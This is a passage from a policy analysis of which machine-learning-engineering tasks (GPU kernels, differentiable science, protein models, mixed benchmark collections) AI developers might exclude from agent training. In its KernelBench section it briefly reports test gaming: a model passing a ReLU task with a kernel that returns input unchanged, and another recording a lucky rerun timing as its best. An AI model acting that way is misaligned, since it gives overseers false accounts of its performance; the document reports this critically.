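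### KernelBench and its successors

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of work into 250 automatically graded tasks. The agent gets a PyTorch program and must produce a faster one with the same output. The tasks cover 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The grader compares the outputs on five random inputs and times both programs. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and more than p times as fast as the original.

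The best models of early 2025 beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on their first attempt. When they could revise their kernels using error messages and timings, their scores rose from 12% to 43% on the first level, from 36% to 72% on the second, and from 12% to 18% on the third.

Zhang and colleagues found two weaknesses in the grader. It timed PyTorch with Tensor Cores switched off for 32-bit numbers, although a single setting turns them on, and its random inputs were all positive. One task was to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which passed the tests and counted as a 374-fold speedup. With a fairer baseline and hidden tests that included negative numbers, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The model had only five independent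 attempts at each task and couldn't test its code, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Timing noise can also distort a score. In April 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview finished an optimisation, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky timing as its new best. A company that rewarded the single fastest run would train its agents to rerun code until they got a lucky timing.

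Several newer benchmarks have little or nothing to do with machine learning. *D2K-Bench* (2026) cites one for database queries on GPUs. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks on fluids, deformable solids and granular materials, each with a reference program that experts optimised. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced correct programs for all 50. Opus 5's programs were faster, but they reached 90% of the experts' speed on only 22% of tasks. None of the six agents tested beat an expert by more than 5%.

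### Training models to write kernels

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 6,000 kernel tasks. They collected operations from two widely used machine learning libraries, had a language model combine up to five of them into new tasks, and removed tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's. The reward was −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. It rose to 2 if the kernel was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beat torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, by that margin.

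| Result on KernelBench | Seed1.6 before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 27.2% | 96.8% | 66.4% |
| Average speed relative to torch.compile | 0.69 | 2.11 | 1.46 |

Shortcuts like GPT-5.5's could account for part of these speeds, since the tests again used five random inputs. Even so, the gain is large enough to be strong evidence for the practice premise.

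The first training attempt collapsed after 17 steps. Code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs, makes up less than 0.01% of pretraining data, and Dai and colleagues blame the collapse on this rarity. They fixed it by training the model on single answers first and then on its own successful attempts. An exclusion rule might withhold more of this skill than of textbook machine learning, because expert kernel code is much scarcer in pretraining data.

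However, stronger general models seem to need less specialised help. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a simple agent loop now beats human experts on many operations. How much those models practised writing kernels in training isn't public, so this could reflect transfer from ordinary programming or plenty of direct practice.

### Results against expert kernels

Chen and colleagues' ForgeKernel uses one Claude model to plan a kernel's structure and another to write the code. It also stores experimentally checked facts about the hardware. Its kernels matched or beat the reference kernels, most of them from expert libraries, in 25 of 29 configurations and were 10% faster on average. *MaxKernel* (2026) reports that agents beat hand-tuned kernels on half of eight workloads for Google's TPUs. On one version of attention, the agents' kernel reached a speedup of 6.74,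 compared with 2.41 for the hand-tuned kernel, but on another it reached only 1.42, compared with 4.65 for the hand-tuned kernel.

In *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a person steered a coding agent with short questions, such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. The agent wrote attention kernels that were 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. An earlier agent that worked alone, with more tools and reference material, stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. The person sent 162 messages and supplied no knowledge of GPU programming that the agent lacked. Oliaro and colleagues have published a list of steering questions, which a company could put in a scaffold to make up for some of the excluded practice.

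These agents did better against experts than the ones in GPUPhysBench, but the comparison isn't fair. GPUPhysBench allowed 30 or 60 minutes per task, while the steered agent worked through long campaigns. Han and colleagues also point out that the best methods for language model kernels are largely public. An agent has fewer examples to copy for a new simulation, so agents have a good deal to gain from practice on simulation kernels.

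### What kernel skill is worth to an AI company

The clearest example comes from Anthropic's video for investors in its share offering, transcribed by Willison (2026). In it, co-founder Tom Brown says that moving to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months. When Anthropic began using AMD's GPUs in 2026, its Mythos model got Claude running on them in three days, with almost no human help, and "ported or wrote almost 100% of the kernels".

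Brown was speaking to prospective investors and didn't say how fast the new kernels were. SemiAnalysis describes the same work as bringing up the inference software, which runs a finished model, and notes that most of AMD's own kernels are open source, so the model had existing code to build on. The port still shows why kernel skill matters for AI development, because a language model can't run efficiently on a chip that lacks fast kernels for its operations. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, and the port made it possible to use that computing power months earlier than the old method would have.

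Faster kernels also act like more computing power on chips a company already has. If attention takes a fifth of the time needed to serve a model, and a new kernel makes it 1.46 times as fast, the total time falls to

0.8 + 0.2/1.46 ≈ 0.94

of what it was. The same GPUs then do about 7% more work, and a company with 100,000 of them gains the equivalent of almost 7,000 more. Training benefits in the same way, though it also needs kernels for the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. The gain over a well-tuned kernel will usually be modest, as ForgeKernel's 10% suggests. Much larger gains are likely on new chips and new operations, for which nobody has yet written a good kernel.

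The case against excluding kernel tasks is that many people outside AI also need fast GPU code. Sun and colleagues mention video games, aerospace engineering and manufacturing. Faster code also uses less electricity for the same job, although cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it. Simulation has some connection with AI, because simulators produce training data for robots. But an agent that speeds up a model of airflow over a wing mostly helps aerospace engineers, and a rule that excluded that work would be too broad.

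### Three possible dividing lines

A rule could sort kernels by operation. This works for attention, which few programs outside machine learning use, but it can't distinguish a kernel used for the bridge from one used for the language model if both perform the same operation.

The exclusion rule could also classify a kernel by the software that will use it. *HPC-Bench* (2026) takes its kernels from complete scientific programs and runs the whole program to check each replacement, so a reviewer can easily see what the code is for. A supplier could still put a language model's matrix multiplication inside a bridge simulation. For most other kernels, though, the intended use changes the work involved. Simulations often track particles whose neighbours keep changing, which requires irregular memory access. *Metal-Sci* (2026) divides ten scientific kernels into six groups because the standard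 recipe for one group doesn't work for the next. That suggests practice on particle kernels would teach an agent only part of what it needs to write attention kernels. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and it would make a good effect test.

The grader's test cases are a better guide than its type to whether a kernel task counts as machine learning engineering, since Sun and colleagues score speed in the same way as KernelBench. The attention kernels that Oliaro and colleagues produced for Nvidia's Hopper chips had to pass 182 scenarios, which covered low precision and the memory layouts that language model servers use. A supplier would find it hard to present a task with those test cases as physics.

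The AMD port is a good reason not to admit every kernel task that scores only correctness. Zhang and colleagues found that correct kernels are much easier to write than fast ones, but when a chip is new, a set of kernels that merely works is already valuable.

### Rulings

The broad-rule column assumes that the rule also counts software for training or running a learned model, which its wording leaves out.

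| Kind of task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parser, register allocation or loop optimisation in a general compiler | Admit | Admit |
| Kernel for a simulation, graphics or database program, other than matrix multiplication | Admit | Admit |
| Kernel for an image-recognition network | Hold for an effect test | Exclude |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel scored on speed | Exclude | Exclude |
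| Attention kernel, or moving a language model's kernels to a new chip | Exclude | Exclude |
| Compiler for machine learning programs | Exclude | Exclude |

The rule excludes matrix multiplication but admits deduplication, although both skills serve AI and ordinary work equally well. Excluding only the language model's version of matrix multiplication would again achieve nothing, so the rule must admit or exclude both versions. Excluding both does little harm to other users, because a physicist who needs to multiply matrices normally calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's ready-made library, and agents can still practise calling it. Agents can also still learn the idea of tiling from loop optimisation, so the exclusion won't withhold everything.

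KernelBench contains matrix multiplications as well as operations from image networks, so staff would have to sort its tasks one by one. General compiler tools need a similar check because several machine learning compilers are built on LLVM, a toolkit that also compiles ordinary software. Staff should admit an LLVM task unless its grader measures how fast machine learning programs run.

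## Scientific computing that uses neural networks or automatic differentiation

Most scientific computing involves no learning. A scientist writes down the equations for a bridge, a star or a weather system, and a program solves them step by step. Both rules allow this work. The doubtful tasks use one of three techniques that science shares with machine learning. Automatic differentiation calculates how a program's result depends on each input by applying the chain rule of calculus to every operation the program performs. A neural surrogate is a neural network that imitates a slow simulator. A learned optimiser is a trained program that replaces the fixed formula for adjusting the unknowns in a problem.

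### Heat flow in a metal rod

Suppose someone heats the middle of a metal rod whose ends sit in ice water at 0°C. The temperature T then follows the heat equation,

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²,

where α is the metal's conductivity divided by the heat needed to warm a unit volume by one degree. To solve the equation, a program tracks the temperature at evenly spaced points and moves forward in short time steps. At each step it updates point i by

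new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + r(Tᵢ₋₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁),

where r is α times the time step, divided by the square of the spacing. Take three points inside the rod, at 0, 100 and 0 degrees, and let r be 0.2. After one step the temperatures are 20, 60 and 20. After two they are 24, 44 and 24.

The method requires no fitting, but the computation grows quickly as the spacing between points shrinks. The method becomes unstable if r is too large, so halving the spacing requires four times as many steps. In three dimensions, it also requires eight times as many points, so the total computation increases 32-fold.

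If the conductivity is unknown but a thermometer reads 44 degrees at the middle of the rod after two steps, an agent can use gradient descent through the solver to recover r, and from it the conductivity.

1. The agent guesses that r is 0.1 and runs the solver. The temperatures are 10, 80 and 10 after one step, and the middle is at 66 after two. That is 22 degrees too high, so the squared error is 484.
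2. The program then works backwards. The error changes by 2 × 22 = 44 for each degree of change in the final temperature.
3. In the second time step, the solver multiplied r by 10 − 160 + 10 = −140. This step therefore contributes 44 × (−140) = −6,160 to the derivative of the error with respect to r.
4. Going back through the same step, the program finds how the error depends on the three earlier temperatures: 4.4, 35.2 and 4.4.
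5. In the first time step, the solver multiplied r by 100, −200 and 100 at the three points. The contribution is 4.4 × 100 − 35.2 × 200 + 4.4 × 100 = −6,160.
6. The derivative is −12,320, so a larger r would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.000008, the new guess is 0.1986, and the solver gives 44.2 degrees.

Steps 2 to 5 are reverse-mode automatic differentiation and also backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. Each time step corresponds to a layer that takes three numbers and returns three, and r corresponds to a weight that both layers share. A language model has billions of weights and the rod simulation has only one, but the backward pass follows the same rules. The results differ because the agent ends up with a property of a metal instead of a general model.

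Scientists use the reverse direction for the same reason as AI developers. If the conductivity differed at 10,000 places, an agent that nudged each value separately would need 10,001 runs of the solver. One forward and one backward pass give all 10,000 derivatives, usually with about as much computation as a few runs. Weather services have used this algorithm, which they call the adjoint method, since the 1990s to find the starting conditions that best match recent observations.

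In the third version, a neural network replaces the solver. The agent runs the solver several thousand times with different conductivities and starting temperatures, trains the network to predict the final temperatures, and tests it on held-out runs. This would not be worthwhile for one rod, which a laptop can simulate in well under a second. But if each simulation takes an hour and the network needs 2,000 of them, it starts to save time after replacing about 2,000 further simulations.

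Published speedups for surrogates may be overstated. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the field for weak baselines and reporting bias. In the rod example, the solver above has to take very short time steps, while an implicit solver, which finds all the new temperatures together, can take much longer ones. A network could easily be faster than the first solver but slower than the implicit one, so the first solver alone would be a weak baseline.

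### What the tests say about the three versions

The table applies the five tests literally and counts every learned model, as the broad rule does. The graders check the temperatures in the first version, the conductivity in the second, and the network's accuracy on new rods in the third.

| Test | Solve for the temperatures | Recover the conductivity | Train a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Admit | Exclude if the sandbox has a machine learning library | Exclude |
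| Output | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| Reward | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| Skill | Admit | Admit, with some doubt | Open to dispute |
| Effect | Too small to measure alone | Too small to measure alone | Too small to measure alone |

Under the narrow rule, the output and reward tests admit the surrogate as well, because it isn't a general-purpose language model.

The subject test gives the wrong answer on the second version because scientists often write differentiable solvers in PyTorch or JAX, another training library, so a keyword search would flag the task. The doubt about skill has a better basis. Over thousands of time steps, the derivatives can shrink toward zero or grow without limit, as they can in deep networks. An agent that learns to diagnose this in a simulation has learned something useful for training neural networks. But the problem is a standard textbook topic, and an agent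 fitting one conductivity will seldom encounter it.

Read literally, the broad rule could also count the solver as a learned model once it contains a fitted number. The exemption for models that an agent fits to estimate something covers this case, provided the grader scores the conductivity and not predictions for other rods. A supplier can avoid the problem by asking for the conductivity, since an agent with the right value can also predict the temperatures.

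Some tasks combine the second and third versions. If conductivity changes with temperature in an unknown way, the agent can replace r with a small network and train it using the same backward pass. The narrow rule admits this task, but the broad rule excludes it if the grader scores the network's predictions.

### Biology by building predictive models

Two Anthropic system cards, from June and September 2026, report results on two tests in which the agent does biology largely by machine learning. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished data for both tests, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic uses the results to judge biological risk, and a company might keep such tasks out of training for that reason alone, whatever its rule on machine learning.

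In the RNA test, the agent receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from a measurement that the instructions don't identify. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic notes that doing well requires "engineering expressive model architectures" as well as careful analysis. The agent gets a graphics processor and two hours of tool use.

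Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, with a limit of two to three hours. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of these people's scores and the best score, and ran each model eight times. In June, Claude Mythos 5's average passed the first threshold for both prediction and design, and its predictions also beat the 90th percentile. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person had. In September, Anthropic reported similar averages for Mythos 5.1, and one of that model's attempts beat the best person at prediction.

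Anthropic also gave the models eight earlier attempts and their scores to learn from, and extended the time to 24 hours. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Earlier models had improved on every measure except prediction accuracy across the whole dataset. This set-up resembles an ordinary research loop, in which each experiment starts from the results of the last.

The RNA test counts as machine learning engineering under the reward test, because a better predictive model raises the score. It would not count under the output test, because the agent hands in predictions, designs and a written report, and a reviewer who looked only at the subject would file it under biology. It resembles a Kaggle competition with a design task attached, so the narrow rule should admit it and the broad rule should exclude it.

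The second test concerns the protein shell, or capsid, of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies. The agent receives 1,000 modified versions of the capsid and estimates the probability that each will assemble correctly. It has 24 hours and one H100, with no internet access and no labelled examples, and it can submit only once. Anthropic ran the test under five conditions, three of which differ only in the training data. The rule treats them differently.

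| What the agent may use | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | Admit | Admit |
| ESM-2, a ready-made protein language model | Admit | Admit if the agent only runs it |
| Public protein sequences, with instructions to train its own protein language model (three versions) | Hold for an effect test | Exclude |

The last row is a hard case for the narrow rule because a protein language model isn't general-purpose, but an agent trains it much as a developer pretrains a model on text. The agent treats amino acids as letters, trains a network to predict missing ones, and has to choose a network size that suits a fixed amount of computing. The task's three versions supply general protein data, virus data or both, so they also give the agent practice in judging training data.

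In June, the models differed in how well they made that judgement. The virus data came from a different variety of the virus, and several earlier models did worse with it than without it. Mythos 5 did about equally well in all five conditions and had the highest median score in each. In September, Mythos 5.1 led with reasoning alone and with the general protein data, but fell slightly behind Claude Opus 5 when the virus data was included. Anthropic has no human scores for this test.

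Anthropic's models also beat a simple use of ESM-2 by reasoning alone, and Anthropic says in its launch announcement that it had not explicitly trained them for this task. An agent can therefore do at least this piece of biology without building a model, which suggests that biologists would lose little if the last row were held back.

### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, covers a much wider range of work. Its first release, in August 2026, has 70 tasks: 19 from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the Earth sciences. Scientists proposed 920 tasks based on their own research, and reviewers accepted 7.6% of them. Hidden tests grade the files an agent produces. The leaderboard lists no human scores, although researchers have done the underlying work.

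Scores rose quickly after the release.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 40.0% on the leaderboard, 52.6% in Anthropic's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 74.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 77% |

The leaderboard scores come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, and the figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The last row adds the 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts OpenAI first on this benchmark. The two figures for Fable 5.1 differ by more than chance easily explains, even though Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and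 Fable 5 are close to the leaderboard's.

The benchmark's developers want AI companies to train for this kind of work. In *Terminal-Bench-Science*, Dillmann (2026) hoped that scientists would contribute workflows and that "frontier labs optimize against them". Companies that do so will need many similar environments. The sample tasks Snorkel AI describes show how mixed such a collection is.

| Sample task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
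|---|---|---|
| Prove an inequality in the proof-checking language Lean | Admit | Admit |
| Locate a crack by matching a simulation to measurements | Admit | Admit |
| Classify 40 lakes in Greenland from satellite images, using experts' written instructions | Admit | Admit if the agent applies the instructions itself |
| Infer how a system behaves from noisy data and predict cases held back | Admit | Exclude |
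| Rank genomic prediction models by how well they work on new kinds of cell | Admit | Exclude |

The crack task poses the same kind of problem as the conductivity task, except that the unknown is a position. In the last task, the agent evaluates learned models, which is enough to meet the broad rule. Staff should check whether those models are genomic language models and whether the agent trains any of them. If both are true, staff should group the task with the protein language model task and hold it until an effect test has been run.

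### Learned optimisers

In the conductivity problem, the agent had to choose a step size of 0.000008. With a much larger one, the guesses would have overshot, and with a much smaller one, they would have crept towards the answer. A learned optimiser takes over this decision. Its update is

r ← r + f(g, h; φ),

where g is the current derivative, h is a summary of earlier ones, and f is usually a small network with weights φ. The agent trains f on many rods with different conductivities. An inner loop uses f to make, say, five updates for each rod. An outer loop then changes φ so that the error left after those five updates is smaller on average.

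This is the hardest technique to classify, because f receives only derivatives and past updates. The same file could be used in a language model's training run without changing its format. It would probably work badly there, because a language model has billions of weights and its derivatives vary with each batch of text, whereas the rod problem has one unknown and exact derivatives.

But what the agent learns matters more than the file. To build a good optimiser for physics, the agent has to choose what information the optimiser receives, train it on varied problems, keep a long chain of updates stable, and check that it works on new problems. The agent would need to do the same to build an optimiser for language models. It learns much less about improving the training process itself from building a surrogate.

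Better optimisers are also worth a lot. If a new one reached the same quality in 10% fewer steps, without using more compute per step, a company with 100,000 GPUs could train as much as if it had about 11,000 more.

The grader's test problems are a weaker guide for learned optimisers than for kernels, because building a learned optimiser involves much the same work whatever it optimises. A task whose test problems include training a language model should be excluded under both rules. When all the test problems come from physics, the narrow rule as worded admits the task, but holding the task for an effect test would be safer. Science would lose little in the meantime, because agents could still practise with standard optimisers, which handle most scientific fitting well.

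The exclusion would be too broad if it covered hand-designed numerical methods. Muon, an optimiser that some language model developers use, relies on Newton–Schulz iteration, an old technique for approximating functions of matrices. A rule that excluded every method with a possible use in training would exclude much of numerical mathematics.

### What science would lose under the broad rule

The broad rule would still let agents practise solving equations and estimating physical quantities, but not building predictive models, which some sciences now depend on. In one project, Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for over a week on data from millions of cells in 138 animal species. It designed and trained a network to identify cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. According to Anthropic, the network outperformed a recent model published in *Science* that was 100 times as large.

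The broad rule could affect even work that trains no models. Mythos 5, given protein design software and no human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing candidate drugs, and Anthropic is following up strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. Many protein design tools are neural networks, and the agent had to choose which to use. A reviewer who reads the rule literally could count that choice as evaluating learned models, so the rule should exempt the use of ready-made scientific networks.

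Agents also have room to improve in the fields where predictive models matter most. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of its attempts at mathematical tasks but about 60% of those in the life sciences. If the rule excluded scientific tasks that use machine learning, agents would still have read about machine learning, but the loss would be considerable. The gain would depend on how far practice with small scientific networks carries over to language models.

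### Rulings

| Technique | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical solver with nothing to fit | Admit | Admit |
| Automatic differentiation used to estimate physical quantities | Admit | Admit if the grader scores the quantities |
| Surrogate or predictive model for one scientific problem | Admit | Exclude |
| Protein language model, or one large network trained on many kinds of simulation | Hold for an effect test | Exclude |
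| Learned optimiser tested only on scientific problems | Hold for an effect test | Exclude |
| Any optimiser tested on training language models | Exclude | Exclude |

The fourth row includes large surrogates because an agent could train one on a collection such as The Well, which contains simulations from many areas of physics. At that scale, the agent would have to mix data sources and spread the training over many processors, as language model developers do.

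Work on an automatic differentiation library itself needs the same check as work on LLVM. Staff should admit a task that involves correcting a derivative or supporting a new mathematical function, but not one whose grader measures how fast a language model trains. When the company tests the combined effect of the Kaggle-style tasks, it should include the surrogate and predictive modeling tasks that the narrow rule admits, since they teach many of the same habits.

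## Code repositories and task collections that mix machine learning with other work

The rulings so far each cover one kind of task, but environments usually come in collections, and suppliers build many of them from public code repositories. A company could apply the exclusion rule to a single task, to everything from one repository, or to a whole collection. In principle the task is the right unit, because each task has its own grader. Using larger units saves work but groups together tasks that the rule treats differently.

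### Environments built from repositories

A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. To turn a past change into a task, a program restores the code as it stood before the change and gives the agent the original bug report. The leap-year task has this form, and its grader is typical. *SWE-Hub* (2026) instead removes working code from a project and has the agent rebuild it from requirements documents that other agents wrote. Mehta and colleagues had experts write new requests for existing projects.

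Some of these projects are machine learning libraries. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and 229 of them (10%) come from scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning. In SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, 32 of the 500 tasks come from scikit-learn. Among collections meant for training, SWE-Gym includes MONAI, a library for training networks on medical images, and R2E-Gym includes Orange, a data-mining toolkit. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. It probably contains much less machine learning, because its repositories hold business applications, business-to-business services and developer tools.

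Three scikit-learn issues in SWE-bench show how much tasks from one library can differ.

- **Packaging:** a function that prints the versions of installed packages, for use in bug reports, left out a package called joblib. The repair adds one word to a list.
- **A metric:** several metrics that measure how closely two groupings of the same items agree crashed on some text labels, because the input check tried to turn the labels into numbers.
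- **A training loop:** a classifier that can stop training early, once its score no longer improves, compared numeric codes for the true classes with text names for the predicted ones. It therefore failed on data with text labels.

The narrow rule admits all three tasks, since none concerns a general-purpose language model. The broad rule admits the first. It excludes the third because the agent has to fit a classifier to check its repair. The second teaches the agent to validate input, which payroll software also needs, though a literal reviewer might exclude it as work on model evaluation.

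A similar-looking repair in another library should be treated differently. In 2024, the developers of Transformers, a library widely used to train language models, corrected how its training loop averaged the loss over several batches. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is (10 × 2 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.1. The old code would have averaged the two averages to get 1.5, giving the short batch too much weight. Both rules should exclude this task because the agent practises checking how a language model learns, but they should still admit a spelling correction in the same library's manual.

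The repository a task comes from is therefore a reason to check the task but a poor reason to exclude it. For tasks built from past changes, the original repair is also unusually good evidence. If that repair changed only documentation or installation files, a program can admit the task without a reviewer.

### What the mixed collections contain

Terminal-Bench is a series of benchmarks in which agents do varied work through a command line. Companies can buy training tasks in this style. Mehta and colleagues used 700 such tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Why Frontier Agents Fail Real Engineering Work* (2026) advertises a dataset of thousands. The table gives the published make-up of three collections.

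| Collection | Tasks | Machine learning | Security | Scientific computing | System administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 7 (7.9%) | 8 (9.0%) | 8 (9.0%) | 9 (10.1%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5 (25%) | No such category | No such category | No such category |
| TerminalWorld | 1,530 | 18 (1.2%) | 126 (8.2%) | 30 (2.0%) | 191 (12.5%) |

The first row comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* and combines two categories, "model-training" (4 tasks) and "machine-learning" (3). *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from command-line sessions that developers recorded and shared online. Machine learning tasks are rare in it, perhaps because few people record a training run that takes hours.

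The categories undercount machine learning tasks. Judging by the task names in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), at least ten Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks have some connection with machine learning, so at least three must be in other categories. The ten include "torch-tensor-parallelism", which concerns splitting a network's layers across processors, and "reshard-c4-data", which concerns a well-known pretraining text dataset.

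Version 3 of Terminal-Bench has 74 tasks in seven domains: software, science, machine learning, operations, security, hardware and media. Version 4 keeps 66 of them. Neither version seems to have a published count for each domain. About a dozen of the task names listed in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026), roughly one in six, suggest machine learning. Names can mislead, though. For example, "kv-live-surgery" could be about a key-value database or the cache in a language model server. The type of file an agent submits may be a better first clue, since submissions range from model checkpoints to the music scores in Terminal-Bench, and a program can recognise a checkpoint.

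The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are much longer. The paper sorts them into copies of software libraries (8 tasks), copies of commercial products (5), machine learning engineering (5) and algorithms and optimisation (2). The broad rule excludes all five machine learning tasks if it also counts software for running models. It is less clear which of the five the narrow rule excludes.

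| Machine learning task in SWE-Marathon | Narrow rule |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a small Llama model to follow instructions | Exclude |
| Train a GPT-style model whose saved file fits in 32 megabytes | Exclude |
| Write a fast kernel for a step in AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures | Exclude, because the step is mostly matrix multiplication and the grader measures speed |
| Rebuild a framework for testing models that turn text into numerical representations | Hold for an effect test |
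| Move a robot-control network from one training library to another and make it run faster | Hold for an effect test |

A sixth task, scheduling a kernel by hand for a custom processor, is filed under algorithms. It may well be admissible, but a reviewer who relied on the categories would not check which operation the kernel performs.

### Excluding all, some or none of a mixed collection

| Treatment | Labelling work | Typical error |
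|---|---|---|
| Exclude the whole collection | One decision | Loses unrelated tasks, such as 15 of the 20 in SWE-Marathon |
| Decide task by task | A label for every task and a reviewer for the doubtful ones | Treats similar tasks differently, or misses a task with a misleading name |
| Admit everything if the covered share is small | A count based on a sample | Admits tasks that the rule clearly covers |

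Excluding the whole collection makes sense for RSI-Dojo, where every task involves training a language model. Excluding all of Terminal-Bench 2.0 would remove about 80 unrelated tasks along with the ten or so machine learning tasks. If companies refused mixed collections even so, suppliers would probably begin selling the machine learning tasks separately, which would make the rule easier to apply.

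A small-share allowance would save the most work for the least loss, but it would let through more covered tasks as a collection grows. With a limit of 2%, TerminalWorld would pass and Terminal-Bench 2.0 would fail. Under the same limit, a set of 50,000 tasks could include 1,000 covered tasks, more than three times the size of RSI-Dojo. A supplier could get any number of covered tasks through by adding enough uncovered ones.

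Counting tasks also ignores their length. Attempts at SWE-Marathon average 27.2 million tokens, whereas Claude Opus 4.7's attempts at TerminalWorld tasks averaged about 260,000, so one long attempt can involve roughly a hundred times as much text as a short one. An allowance should be a fixed amount of training for the whole company, measured in attempts and tokens, and should cover only the mistakes that staff expect to remain after labelling. There is no good reason to keep a task once a reviewer knows that the rule covers it.

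Deciding task by task is therefore the best default, though even a single task can be too large to admit or exclude as a whole. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each SWE-Marathon task. A project of that size could involve building a complete online shop, with a model that recommends products as one of fifty requirements. Under the broad rule, the simplest solution is to delete that requirement from the instruction and its checks from the grader, and admit the rest.

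### Labels written by a language model

Labelling 10,000 tasks by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about ten months. A language model could do a first pass for about $1,000. This assumes that each task's instruction, grader and reference solution total 20,000 tokens, which would cost about 10 cents to read at the price Desai and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.8.

Some developers already label their tasks in detail. Reflection AI labelled all its command-line training tasks against several taxonomies, with up to 460 tags per task, and used the tags to remove near-duplicates and keep the collection varied. The same tags could be used to apply an exclusion rule, and a developer that has them can hardly argue that labelling is impractical. But the tags would have to be more accurate for an exclusion rule than for keeping training data varied, which still works when many tags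 are wrong.

Several tags per task work better than a single category for applying an exclusion rule. Chu and colleagues categorize each task by its main goal, so a script that backs up a database every night counts as database work. That is sensible in a catalogue, but a task that is mostly about setting up containers could also include a step in which the agent fine-tunes a language model, and a single category wouldn't show it.

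Nobody seems to have published figures on how often language models and people agree about which tasks are machine learning engineering. The nearest measurement concerns a different judgement. Three of TerminalWorld's authors separately read 150 tasks and decided whether each was faithful to the recording it came from. Any two of them agreed on 93 to 95% of the tasks. Their kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.67:

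κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

They judged about 90% of the tasks faithful, so people labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about 83% of the time.

The same thing would happen with machine learning tasks, which are also a small minority. Suppose two labellers each flag 80 of 1,000 tasks and agree on 94% of the full set. They disagree on 60 tasks, so both labellers flagged 50 tasks and only one labeller flagged each of the other 60. More than half of the 110 flagged tasks are therefore in dispute. A company should report agreement on the flagged tasks separately.

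To make labelling easier, the labelling model should see the grader and the reference solution but not the supplier's category, and it should answer narrow questions, such as whether any step trains a language model and whether a better model would raise the score. Using two different labelling models is worth the extra $1,000. A person can then decide the tasks they label differently and check a random sample of the tasks both would admit, in case both models make the same mistake.

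### Environments generated from seed tasks

Programs now write many of the tasks. *Tmax* (2026) distinguishes between environments built from existing repositories or questions and those that a program generates from seed tasks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) aims to generate an unlimited supply of tasks with minimal human supervision. For supervised fine-tuning, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 command-line tasks generated from seeds and 140,000 generated from a list of skills.

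Each generated task needs its own label, because the generators change the seeds too much for the original labels to carry over. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) estimates how often the current agent solves a seed, then makes the task harder, easier or more varied. *SETA* (2026) deliberately changes the mix of categories as well as the difficulty. For example, both rules admit a seed that asks the agent to remove duplicate pages from an archive, but a harder version might ask the agent to choose the pages that best train a small language model, which both rules exclude.

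Staff could remove covered tasks from the seeds and covered skills from the skill list before generation, then run the labelling model on every generated task. A task generated from an excluded seed should stay out unless a reviewer clears it, because a new setting can leave the skill unchanged, as when SandMLE changed the subject of a task from animal photographs to road damage.

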